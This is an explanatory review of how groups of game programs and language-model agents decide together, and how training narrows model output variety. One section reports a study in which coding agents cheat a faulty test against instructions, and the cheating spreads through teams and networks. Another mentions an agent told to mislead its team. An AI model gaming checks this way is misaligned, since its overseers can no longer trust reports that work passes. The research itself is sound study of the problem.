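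*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, by Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, models teams of game programs that vote on each move. In the model, each program has its own biased view of a position, and chance also affects its vote. Copies of one program share the same bias, so voting cancels only the effects of chance, and the team keeps making mistakes however large it becomes. A team of different programs approaches perfect play as it grows, because their biases also cancel. As with the jury theorem, this works only if the biases are largely unrelated. Each program must also lean towards better moves.

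Jiang and colleagues made varied teams by changing the settings of one Go program. These teams significantly outperformed teams of copies with the same settings. The varied teams could do still better when each program ranked several moves instead of choosing only one, since a program's second choice can help decide between two moves that other programs ranked first.

### A team of varied AlphaZero players

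DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, but it still had weaknesses. Zahavy and colleagues trained a smaller version, which solved only 3.64% of a set of puzzles designed to confuse computers, many with positions unlike those in normal games. After practising from the puzzle positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96%. It had failed at first because the positions were unfamiliar.

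The researchers wondered whether a team of players with different habits would have fewer blind spots. They trained ten players that shared one neural network. One learned only to win, while the other nine also received a reward for reaching positions unlike those of their most similar teammate. This reward fell to zero once two players were different enough, so they didn't keep sacrificing strength to be different. The players came to prefer different openings and pawn arrangements.

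On a set of about 200 difficult puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the team of ten players, with a rule for selecting one player's answer, solved 9 percentage points more than the player trained only to win. On the other four sets, the full team gained less than two points or nothing. Perfect selection would have done considerably better on several sets, because often a player found a solution but the rule did not select it.

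Zahavy and colleagues also matched the team against AlphaZero from 74 chess openings, repeating the test with 500 random variations. They measured the advantage in Elo, the usual chess rating scale, on which a 50-point lead means scoring about 57%.

| Player facing AlphaZero | Score | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The player trained only to win | 54.25% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening from past results | 57.18% | 50 |
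| The best player, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

More than half of the 50-point advantage came from a single player, without any teamwork during the game. That player may have learned more by practising against varied teammates, but the comparison used only one full-sized training run of each system, so the difference could be luck. The rest of the advantage came from matching players to openings. The strongest player overall wasn't the best in any particular opening, so good records of past results could usually be used to choose a better one.

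The gain from matching may be smaller than the table suggests, and about 40 Elo points is a safer estimate than 50. Three other selection rules gave an advantage of only 40 or 41 points. The 50-point rule chose the lowest scorer among the players whose average results in an opening were practically tied for best. Those averages differed by at most 0.004 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, which is too little to account for the extra ten points. They probably come from the way the test left out one game at a time. If players have equal records over all the games, the one with the lowest average after a game is left out is the one that did best in that game. The rule was therefore indirectly using the result it was supposed to predict.

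These players never voted on a move. The experiment supports keeping a varied group and choosing the right specialist, but it gives no evidence that the group should compromise. It also doesn't show that the team was bolder than AlphaZero, because the players were rewarded for reaching different positions, which could be quiet or sharp.

### Voting programs since then

The benefits of combining players seem to shrink as each player improves. Obata and colleagues noticed this in 2010, when groups with random evaluations won about 70% of games but groups with normal evaluations won less than 60%. Zahavy and colleagues found that their players disagreed most about openings when they had a moderate amount of time to think. With 400 simulated continuations per move, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per opening, but with 100,000 they chose 1.65. Strong players who can calculate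 further may agree on the best move more often. Or the players may have learned to differ under the time limit they trained with, which was also 400 simulations.

Researchers have also used voting to make game programs less extreme. Some programs adjust their strength to give a human opponent an even game, but they can still play moves that are far too strong or too weak. Kubota (2024), in *Improving Dynamic Strength Adjustment of AlphaDDA with Ensemble Algorithms*, combined several such programs using majority voting and optimistic selection. Both methods produced fewer extreme swings in the evaluation of the game than a single program did, though problems with winning rates remained. This is unusually direct evidence that combining programs can steady a game, but it may not apply to programs designed to win, since these were designed to keep positions even.

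Voting has also remained useful on cheap hardware. In 2026 Hidaka, Ota and colleagues, in *Development of a Shogi AI Using Distributed Computing on Smartphones*, described a system that ran on 30 iPhones and had played in the 35th World Computer Shogi Championship. The phones used differently trained models with added randomness, and voted on each move. The vote predicted moves more accurately than the best single model. Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean more wins, because a system normally gets no credit for finding an unexpected but better move, so this kind of test can favour a group for being conventional.

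Researchers now ask the same questions about language models. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared varied teams with copies of one strong model on 42 tasks, from coding to ethics. With a majority vote, the varied teams did no better than the copies. When a judge chose the best answer instead, the varied teams did better on 38 tasks and tied on the other four. As in Zahavy and colleagues' puzzles, variety helped only if there was a way to recognise the best answer.

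## Groups of language models

Language models can discuss a choice as well as vote on it, so researchers can now use them to repeat the kinds of experiments that psychologists once ran with students. Each member of a group is usually an agent, a copy of a model with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened. To measure whether discussion makes agents more cautious, researchers need to know what the same agents choose alone, and they need a task in which some options are clearly riskier than others. Many experiments on groups of models lack at least one of these.

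### Pairs of agents in a game of risk

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents the predator game that Deng, Garg and Mobbs had designed for people. The agents played first alone and then in pairs under the same halfway rule. The first of the nine locations is worth 1 point, the second 4, and the ninth 81, but attacks become more likely further along, and an agent loses 10 points for each one. Agents had to learn the chances of attack from experience.

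All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. In the main experiment, 800 of them also received a profile of a sentence or two describing their attitude to risk. Playing alone, agents with the boldest profile chose location 7.18 on average, those with the middle profile 4.45 and those with the most cautious 3.11. Okada and colleagues formed 400 pairs, some with matching profiles and some with different ones.

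The agents in each pair moved towards each other, as people had done. The more cautious agent moved about 0.67 of a step and the bolder one 0.36, whereas among people the bolder partner moved further (0.54 of a step, against 0.34 for the more cautious one). Pairing therefore made these agents slightly bolder on average and people slightly more cautious.

The cautious agents had good reason to go further forward, since alone they earned 7.70 points per round, compared with 14.68 for the boldest. The Ethiopian farmers who gave way to bolder partners were in a similar position. But people playing this game faced the same payoffs as the agents, so payoffs can't fully explain why the two differed. People adjusted strongly when they were far from their partner and responded to the partner's latest move, while agents reacted weakly to the distance and not detectably to the move.

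The profiles make these results hard to interpret. Okada and colleagues dropped the two texts that most plainly told agents to avoid risk, because every agent given them stayed at location 1 for the whole game. The "averse" profile they used instead told agents that the best choice was the one with the highest average payoff, and to weigh gains and losses evenly. Those instructions describe risk neutrality, yet agents who received them played more cautiously than those with the "neutral" profile, so the labels describe the agents' behavior rather than their instructions.

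Okada and colleagues also ran 100 agents without profiles, in 50 pairs, which is a better test of how the model behaves when it hasn't been assigned an attitude toward risk.

| | People | Agents without profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average location chosen alone | 4.94 | 4.26 |
| Average location chosen in pairs | 4.85 | 4.01 |
| Rounds alone that ended in an attack | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| Points per round alone | 11.40 | 11.62 |
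| Points per round in pairs | 12.77 | 11.40 |

These agents were more cautious than people, both alone and in pairs. They varied about half as much as people did. Their caution didn't hurt their results when they played alone, but having a partner helped people and not the agents. The agents' choices fell by a quarter of a step in pairs. This may be a small cautious shift, but every agent played alone first, so some of the change could have come from further experience with the predators.

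All these results come from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. Questioning 800 copies of it is more like questioning one person 800 times, in different moods, than like questioning 800 people. The large sample gives a precise estimate of how this model responds to these instructions, but provides little evidence about other models.

### When discussion makes models bolder

Discussion can also make models more willing to act. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Copies of a model rated the acceptability of the act from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three.

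Groups found direct harm of this kind more acceptable than lone models did, with the odds of a higher rating about 80% greater across all six models. The shift appeared in every model, though for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly on dilemmas about indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several, apparently because they pay more attention to the consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the models. Some seemed to become more impartial and others more willing to break moral rules. However, the paper's impartiality figures for individual models mostly have the opposite sign to its overall result, which makes the explanation less certain than the shift.

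These dilemmas measure reluctance to act, which people often call caution. They don't measure risk aversion, because the outcomes are certain. The models were less reluctant to act after discussion, but the extra rounds alone might have changed their ratings. A lone model that reconsidered its answer six times would make a fairer comparison.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recreated several hundred groups from an earlier human study, using one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o for each person. The groups chose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Both people and models took more risk when the description was about lives lost. This held for individuals, groups of equals and leaders with advisers, so group discussion evidently didn't stop the wording from influencing people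 or models.

Wording also matters in simulations of group polarisation. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added instructions to agents' profiles and found that some instructions produced more discussion without making the group's opinions more extreme. In another simulation, about contributing to a common fund, different wordings of the same rule moved the result in opposite directions. A researcher who tries only one wording could easily mistake its effect for a general tendency of groups.

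### What happens as the group grows

Most of these groups had two or three members. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of up to tens of thousands of agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two agents each chose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five encounters, and nearly every population eventually settled on one word. To make large populations practical to simulate, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to run the simulations.

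A slight preference in individual agents often became a strong one in the population, as it can under majority voting. But some populations developed a preference that their individual agents didn't have, and others reversed their agents' preference. With one pair of words, copies of Llama 3.1 favoured the first when they had no history, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the second.

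Memory can produce that reversal, although vote counting can't. Suppose agents slightly favour word A at first but give it up after a single mismatch, while agents who have used word B keep trying it. Word B will spread even though fewer agents would have chosen it first. Testing one agent with an empty memory wouldn't reveal this.

Larger populations were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, those that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This suggests that a large group of copies could make the same choice every time, whether cautious or risky. The experiment doesn't show that large groups choose more cautiously, because neither word was riskier than the other.

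### Prudence as a fixed habit

A group that always pays to prevent a disaster can look prudent without responding to the danger. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players each started with 40 units, and in each of ten rounds a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a probability the players knew.

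If every player contributes the fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of catastrophe, and so expects 40(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so a risk-neutral group should contribute only if a catastrophe is more likely than not. A very risk-averse group might contribute at lower risks too, but no attitude to risk justifies contributing when the risk is zero.

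Four of the five models paid anyway.

| Model (six copies playing together) | Average contribution at zero risk | With the player's goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The first column shows results under the original instructions, which called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach its target. Neutral wording alone made little difference to most models. The second column shows results under neutral instructions that also said the player cared only about their own final payoff. This removed most contributions at zero risk, but Claude Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 units when the risk was only 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

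The models' answers to direct questions didn't predict their play. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more on average, and changed their answers as the risk changed. But under the original instructions, they contributed almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. An engineer who tested these models only at high risk would have seen sensible, cooperative behaviour and might have concluded that they were weighing the danger. Huynh and colleagues studied only one game, played ten times per condition, but researchers can distinguish caution from habit in other settings too by varying the risk and checking whether the choice changes.

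### Copying a teammate's cheat

Influence between agents can spread rule-breaking as well as caution. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

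When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team members' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

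Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it how to pass. There is some evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, although the code was identical. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

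Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of that work was marked as accepted. One planted cheater was enough to start it. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and two did after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

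Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. How far cheating spreads therefore depends on the model as well as on the group.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

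Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text. They give different answers to the same question only because software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various others the rest. A vote among a few copies may choose the right answer, but a vote among thousands will almost always choose the common wrong one. As with copies of a single Go program, voting removes the effects of chance but not the bias that the copies share.

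In the game with the shared pool, copies of Qwen3-235B paid their share for nine rounds, and then nearly all of them paid nothing in the last round. They reached the target in only 2% of games, although every group would have succeeded if each member had repeated its previous move. Replacing one of the six copies with a copy of Grok 4.20, which overpays, let most groups reach the target.

Discussion doesn't reliably break this pattern. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority opinion of groups after discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even when agents had started with different evidence and opinions. Larger groups don't help much either. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of five copies scored 0.798 on a logic puzzle after discussion and groups of three scored 0.789, a difference that could easily be chance.

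Combining models from different companies helps only modestly, because their errors are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for averaging reviewers' estimates, the average of three such forecasts has 85% of the variance of a single one, and adding more similar models could never reduce it below 77%. The paper gives 0.2 as a typical correlation for human forecasters, at which averaging three forecasts would reduce the variance to 47%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the human figures come from other research and unexpected events make everyone wrong together.

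*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models did this more often if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a basic design. Replacing a weak member of a group with a stronger one may therefore raise the group's average accuracy but make its members' mistakes more alike.

### Compromise when one agent knows best

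Groups of models that know different things can still fail to use that knowledge because they compromise. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent in each team expert information about which items would help survivors of a disaster. The teams ranked the items worse than the expert did alone, even when the other agents knew who the expert was. The gap was larger for teams of eight than for teams of two.

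The shortfall of up to 41.1% on ordinary test questions is measured against a perfect judge who picks whichever model is right on each question, which is a stricter standard than the best single model overall. Teams that didn't know who the expert was came within two percentage points of the best single model on four of the five tests and were 10.5 points behind it on the fifth.

Compromising also protected teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to mislead the others, the teams did only slightly worse. A group that gives little weight to unusual opinions loses the benefit of an expert but also avoids most of the harm from a saboteur. Similarly, a majority vote doesn't count how strongly player 5 prefers the sharp move, whether or not player 5 is right.

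Teams can learn to do better. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, agents learned from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and share information. On five mathematics and physics tests, these teams were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member. A perfect judge choosing among the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the teams must have solved problems that no member had solved alone. Across eight tests, teams gained most where they could recognise correct reasoning once a member had produced it. Human groups choosing between lotteries improved under the same condition.

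### Blame without consequences

Human committees are often cautious because members fear blame. A loan officer who approves a bad loan may lose a promotion, and a reviewer who backs a bad proposal may look foolish. A language model agent has no career to protect, and unless its designers give it a lasting memory, it won't remember the colleagues it has worked with.

Agents can still talk about blame. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, players divided the credit or blame after each round. People who had chosen a safer location than their partner claimed 47% of the credit for successes but accepted only 30% of the blame for attacks. Agents in the same position took 43% of both. Agents split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds. The most biased people had compromised least, but among agents this link disappeared after adjusting for the distance between partners, so researchers could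 predict little about how agents would play from what they said about blame.

Mentioning punishment can still change what agents do. The audit notice reduced copying even though nobody had punished the agents that read it. They may have responded because people in their training texts respond to such notices, or because the notice told them what the task required. Designers could therefore write accountability into an agent's instructions, but they would have to test it on each model, since these experiments give no reason to expect the effect to carry over from one model to another.

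Designers can also create real consequences by keeping the agents that do well and discarding the rest. Huynh and colleagues simulated this by letting agents copy whichever model earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than the rest of its group and so kept more. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In larger populations that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share. Rewarding agents individually can therefore make a group more reckless, even when every member would be safer if they all contributed.

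## How training makes a model's answers more typical or more varied

A vote among copies of one model usually produces the answer the model was already most likely to give. That answer is a kind of group decision, because developers train the model on the text of many writers and the opinions of many raters. How training combines these texts and opinions affects whether the model's answers are typical or unusual.

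### Imitating many writers

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. If 60% of the writers who compare time to something choose a river and 40% a thief, a well-trained base model will give "river" a probability of about 60%.

If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model writes "river" 60% of the time, as a writer drawn at random from the crowd would. If it always takes the most likely word, the model writes "river" every time, as the crowd would if it voted. A setting called the temperature, T, allows choices in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, it squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, so the probability of "river" rises to 69%.

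Training a model only to imitate therefore preserves variety, unless the software removes it, for example by always taking the most likely answer. That method has the usual strengths and weaknesses of a majority vote.

Models given further training as assistants tend to give much less varied answers. In *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a LessWrong post, the model Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Caution does not explain these preferences, since Wednesday, for example, is no safer an answer than Thursday.

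### Pooling people's preferences

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually train it on example answers and then on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

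If 60% of raters prefer a plain joke to an odd one, the plain joke's score is 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same whether every rater were nearly indifferent or 60% loved the plain joke and 40% hated it. A model trained only to get the highest score would tell everyone the plain joke, which is also the joke a majority vote would choose.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Some of this is expected, since small scoring errors matter more when answers are nearly equal. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will still make the assistant more likely to give that answer.

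### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reward models make mistakes, and a model trained only to maximise its score tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Some developers combine several reward models to reduce this problem. They also commonly penalise the assistant for moving away from the reference model, the version from which this stage of training starts. Training then tries to maximise

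expected reward − b × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The number b sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by treating each answer's probability as a variable, requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, and setting the derivatives to zero. For every answer, this gives

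log(new probability) = log(reference probability) + reward/b + a constant.

An answer's new probability is therefore its reference probability times exp(reward/b), divided by the sum of these products over all answers. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model gives a usual answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The usual answer has a reward of 1 and the unusual one has a reward of 2. At b = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the unusual answer's share is 23%. At b = 0.25, the weights are 0.9 × e⁴ = 49 and 0.1 × e⁸ = 298, so its share is 86%. The table also shows the unusual answer's share when its reward is 1 or 0.

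| Strength of penalty (b) | Unusual answer earns 2 | Unusual answer earns 1 | Unusual answer earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 10% | 0.2% |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly gives the usual answer even though the unusual one is twice as good. At b = 1, raising the unusual answer's share to 86% would add 0.76 to the expected reward but 1.59 to the penalty.

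A weak penalty doesn't preserve variety either, because the model concentrates on whichever answer scores higher. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give a b of 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that strength, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. This concentration on one or a few answers is usually called "mode collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

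GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two answers earn the same reward, the rarer one stays just as rare relative to the other, whatever the penalty. In the middle column of the table, the odds stay at nine to one. They propose adding to the rarer answer's reward. In this example, an extra 2.2 × b would make the two equally likely. When they tried this on language models and on a model that designs molecules, it increased variety without lowering quality.

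None of this makes a model risk averse, because the formula uses only the average reward for each answer. An unusual answer that earned a reward of 4 half the time and 0 otherwise would still get a 23% share at b = 1. The penalty discourages unfamiliar answers whether or not their rewards are uncertain.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

If raters scored equally good answers equally, those answers would keep their original odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters don't, because people prefer text that feels familiar. In a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness, they found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. They then used two base models to measure how likely each answer was. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful.

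Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus a × log(reference probability), where a measures the liking for familiar text. They estimated a at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. With this reward, the solution raises the reference probability to the power 1 + a/b, which acts like lowering the temperature. If a is 0.5 and the two answers in the example are equally good, the usual answer's share rises from 90% to 96% at b = 1, and to 99.9% at b = 0.25.

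The estimates may be too high, because the pairs were matched only on correctness. A familiar answer may also be clearer or better organised, in which case raters would be right to call it more helpful. But if the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the raters' preference for conventional answers. It also reports that collapse isn't inevitable, since some models' answers vary more than the data they are supposed to match.

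### How much variety do models lose?

The best-known evidence that models' answers vary little comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

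These scores can be high even when two answers express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of such pairs, written in response to the same request, scored above 0.8, presumably because they shared a subject and a format. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains to be explained. But neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

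Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was one of those with the least varied answers.

Neither study can show whether preference training caused the repetition, because neither compared models before and after it. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison using Tulu 3, a model family with a public version from each stage of training. They asked the models to continue poems and scored how varied the results were.

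| Stage of training | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After training on preferences | 10.8% |

The bigger drop in variety came when the model learned to imitate example answers. Preference training then halved what was left. Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless, since base models often stray from what the user asked for.

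Much of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes together with the probability of each. A model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for a set it gives a typical set, which contains different jokes. This method brought the fully trained Tulu model's variety score back to about 30%. Across several models and writing tasks, it raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level produced by an ordinary request.

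The added variety may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were, on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary requests scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling had a larger lead over a plain list for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had no advantage on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, a request for all the answers reached 90% coverage, compared with 69% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Whether or not the probabilities matter, a user can get more unusual ideas by changing the request, without retraining the model.

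### When training changes a model's taste for risk

The same kind of training can make a model's output narrower and make the model more risk-averse, but these are separate effects. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) measured both. They gave each of 30 models an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it. The models' average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10.

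They then trained copies of a version of Mistral, a small open model that had received little training of this kind, on questions with approved answers. They trained some copies on examples of only one kind of answer (harmless, helpful or honest) and one copy on all three. They gave each copy the bet 100 times.

| Version of Mistral | Average stake out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Original | $6.98 |
| Trained to be harmless | $5.00 |
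| Trained to be helpful | $4.98 |
| Trained to be harmless, helpful and honest | $1.82 |

The harmless version staked exactly $5 every time, which is consistent but not especially cautious, and it called itself risk neutral when asked. The version trained on all three staked much less, although its stakes varied more.

Even the $1.82 doesn't show that caution lost money, because each dollar staked returns a dollar on average, and a risk-neutral person wouldn't care how much they staked. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to divide money between American shares and a safer government bond, after showing them past returns. With average returns from normal times, the original model put 54% into shares and the version trained on all three put in 35%. With returns from recessions, the figures were 43% and 4%. Avoiding shares in a recession may be good judgement, so the gap in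 normal times is better evidence of caution. The version trained on all three also staked the least when the researchers told every model to like risk.

In another test, the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted changes in spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's predictions averaged 0.124, while those of the version trained on all three principles averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues call this excessive caution. But the model had nothing at stake, unlike someone choosing a safe lottery, and it seems more likely to have learned to give one noncommittal answer. Training on a single principle made the predictions more accurate than the original model's.

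The researchers had only about 180 examples, held back a quarter of them for testing, and trained a single small model on the rest. They trained it directly on approved answers, without the reward model and penalty that many developers use. The results show that training for good behaviour can make a model more cautious with money, but they don't show that it usually does.

More recent models seem to have stable attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. The models' ranking from boldest to most cautious stayed mostly the same across the three tasks, but their risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's did. A committee of different models may therefore disagree less about how much risk to take than a committee of people would.

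### Rewarding one attempt or the best of several

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace raters' opinions with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. With only two possible rewards, the method most likely to succeed is best regardless of appetite for risk, but this kind of training can still make the model's answers less varied.

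Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't predict which method will work. If it always uses the first method, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, it succeeds only 50% of the time on one attempt, but two attempts have a 75% chance of including a correct answer. Rewarding single attempts therefore trains the model to stop using the second method, while rewarding the best of two attempts trains it to keep using both. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

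Rewarding the best of several attempts can also favour gambles. Suppose a safe answer always scores 5, while a bold one has a 30% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. A single bold answer averages 3, but the best of eight averages 9.4 because, as with a champion rule, one great success is enough. This helps only if somebody can check all eight answers and discard the failures before acting on any of them.

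Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in another set, and found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

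Other researchers disagree. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training kept the trained model ahead, although the paper itself argues that better results on one attempt come at the expense of results on many.

Both sides may be partly right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve. (Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a 0.2% chance on each attempt would do so 60% of the time.)

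Much of the loss came late in training. After five passes through the training problems, the model solved 37.3% of the problems in two harder sets with one attempt and 75.2% with 256 attempts. After 20 passes, its score with one attempt had barely risen, to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts had fallen to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. The model made eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 12.5%, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model solves, but it makes the model favour fewer solutions. They therefore concentrated training on problems the model failed all eight times, and also gave successes less weight. The table compares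 their method with GRPO, a standard training method.

| Percentage solved | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard training | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
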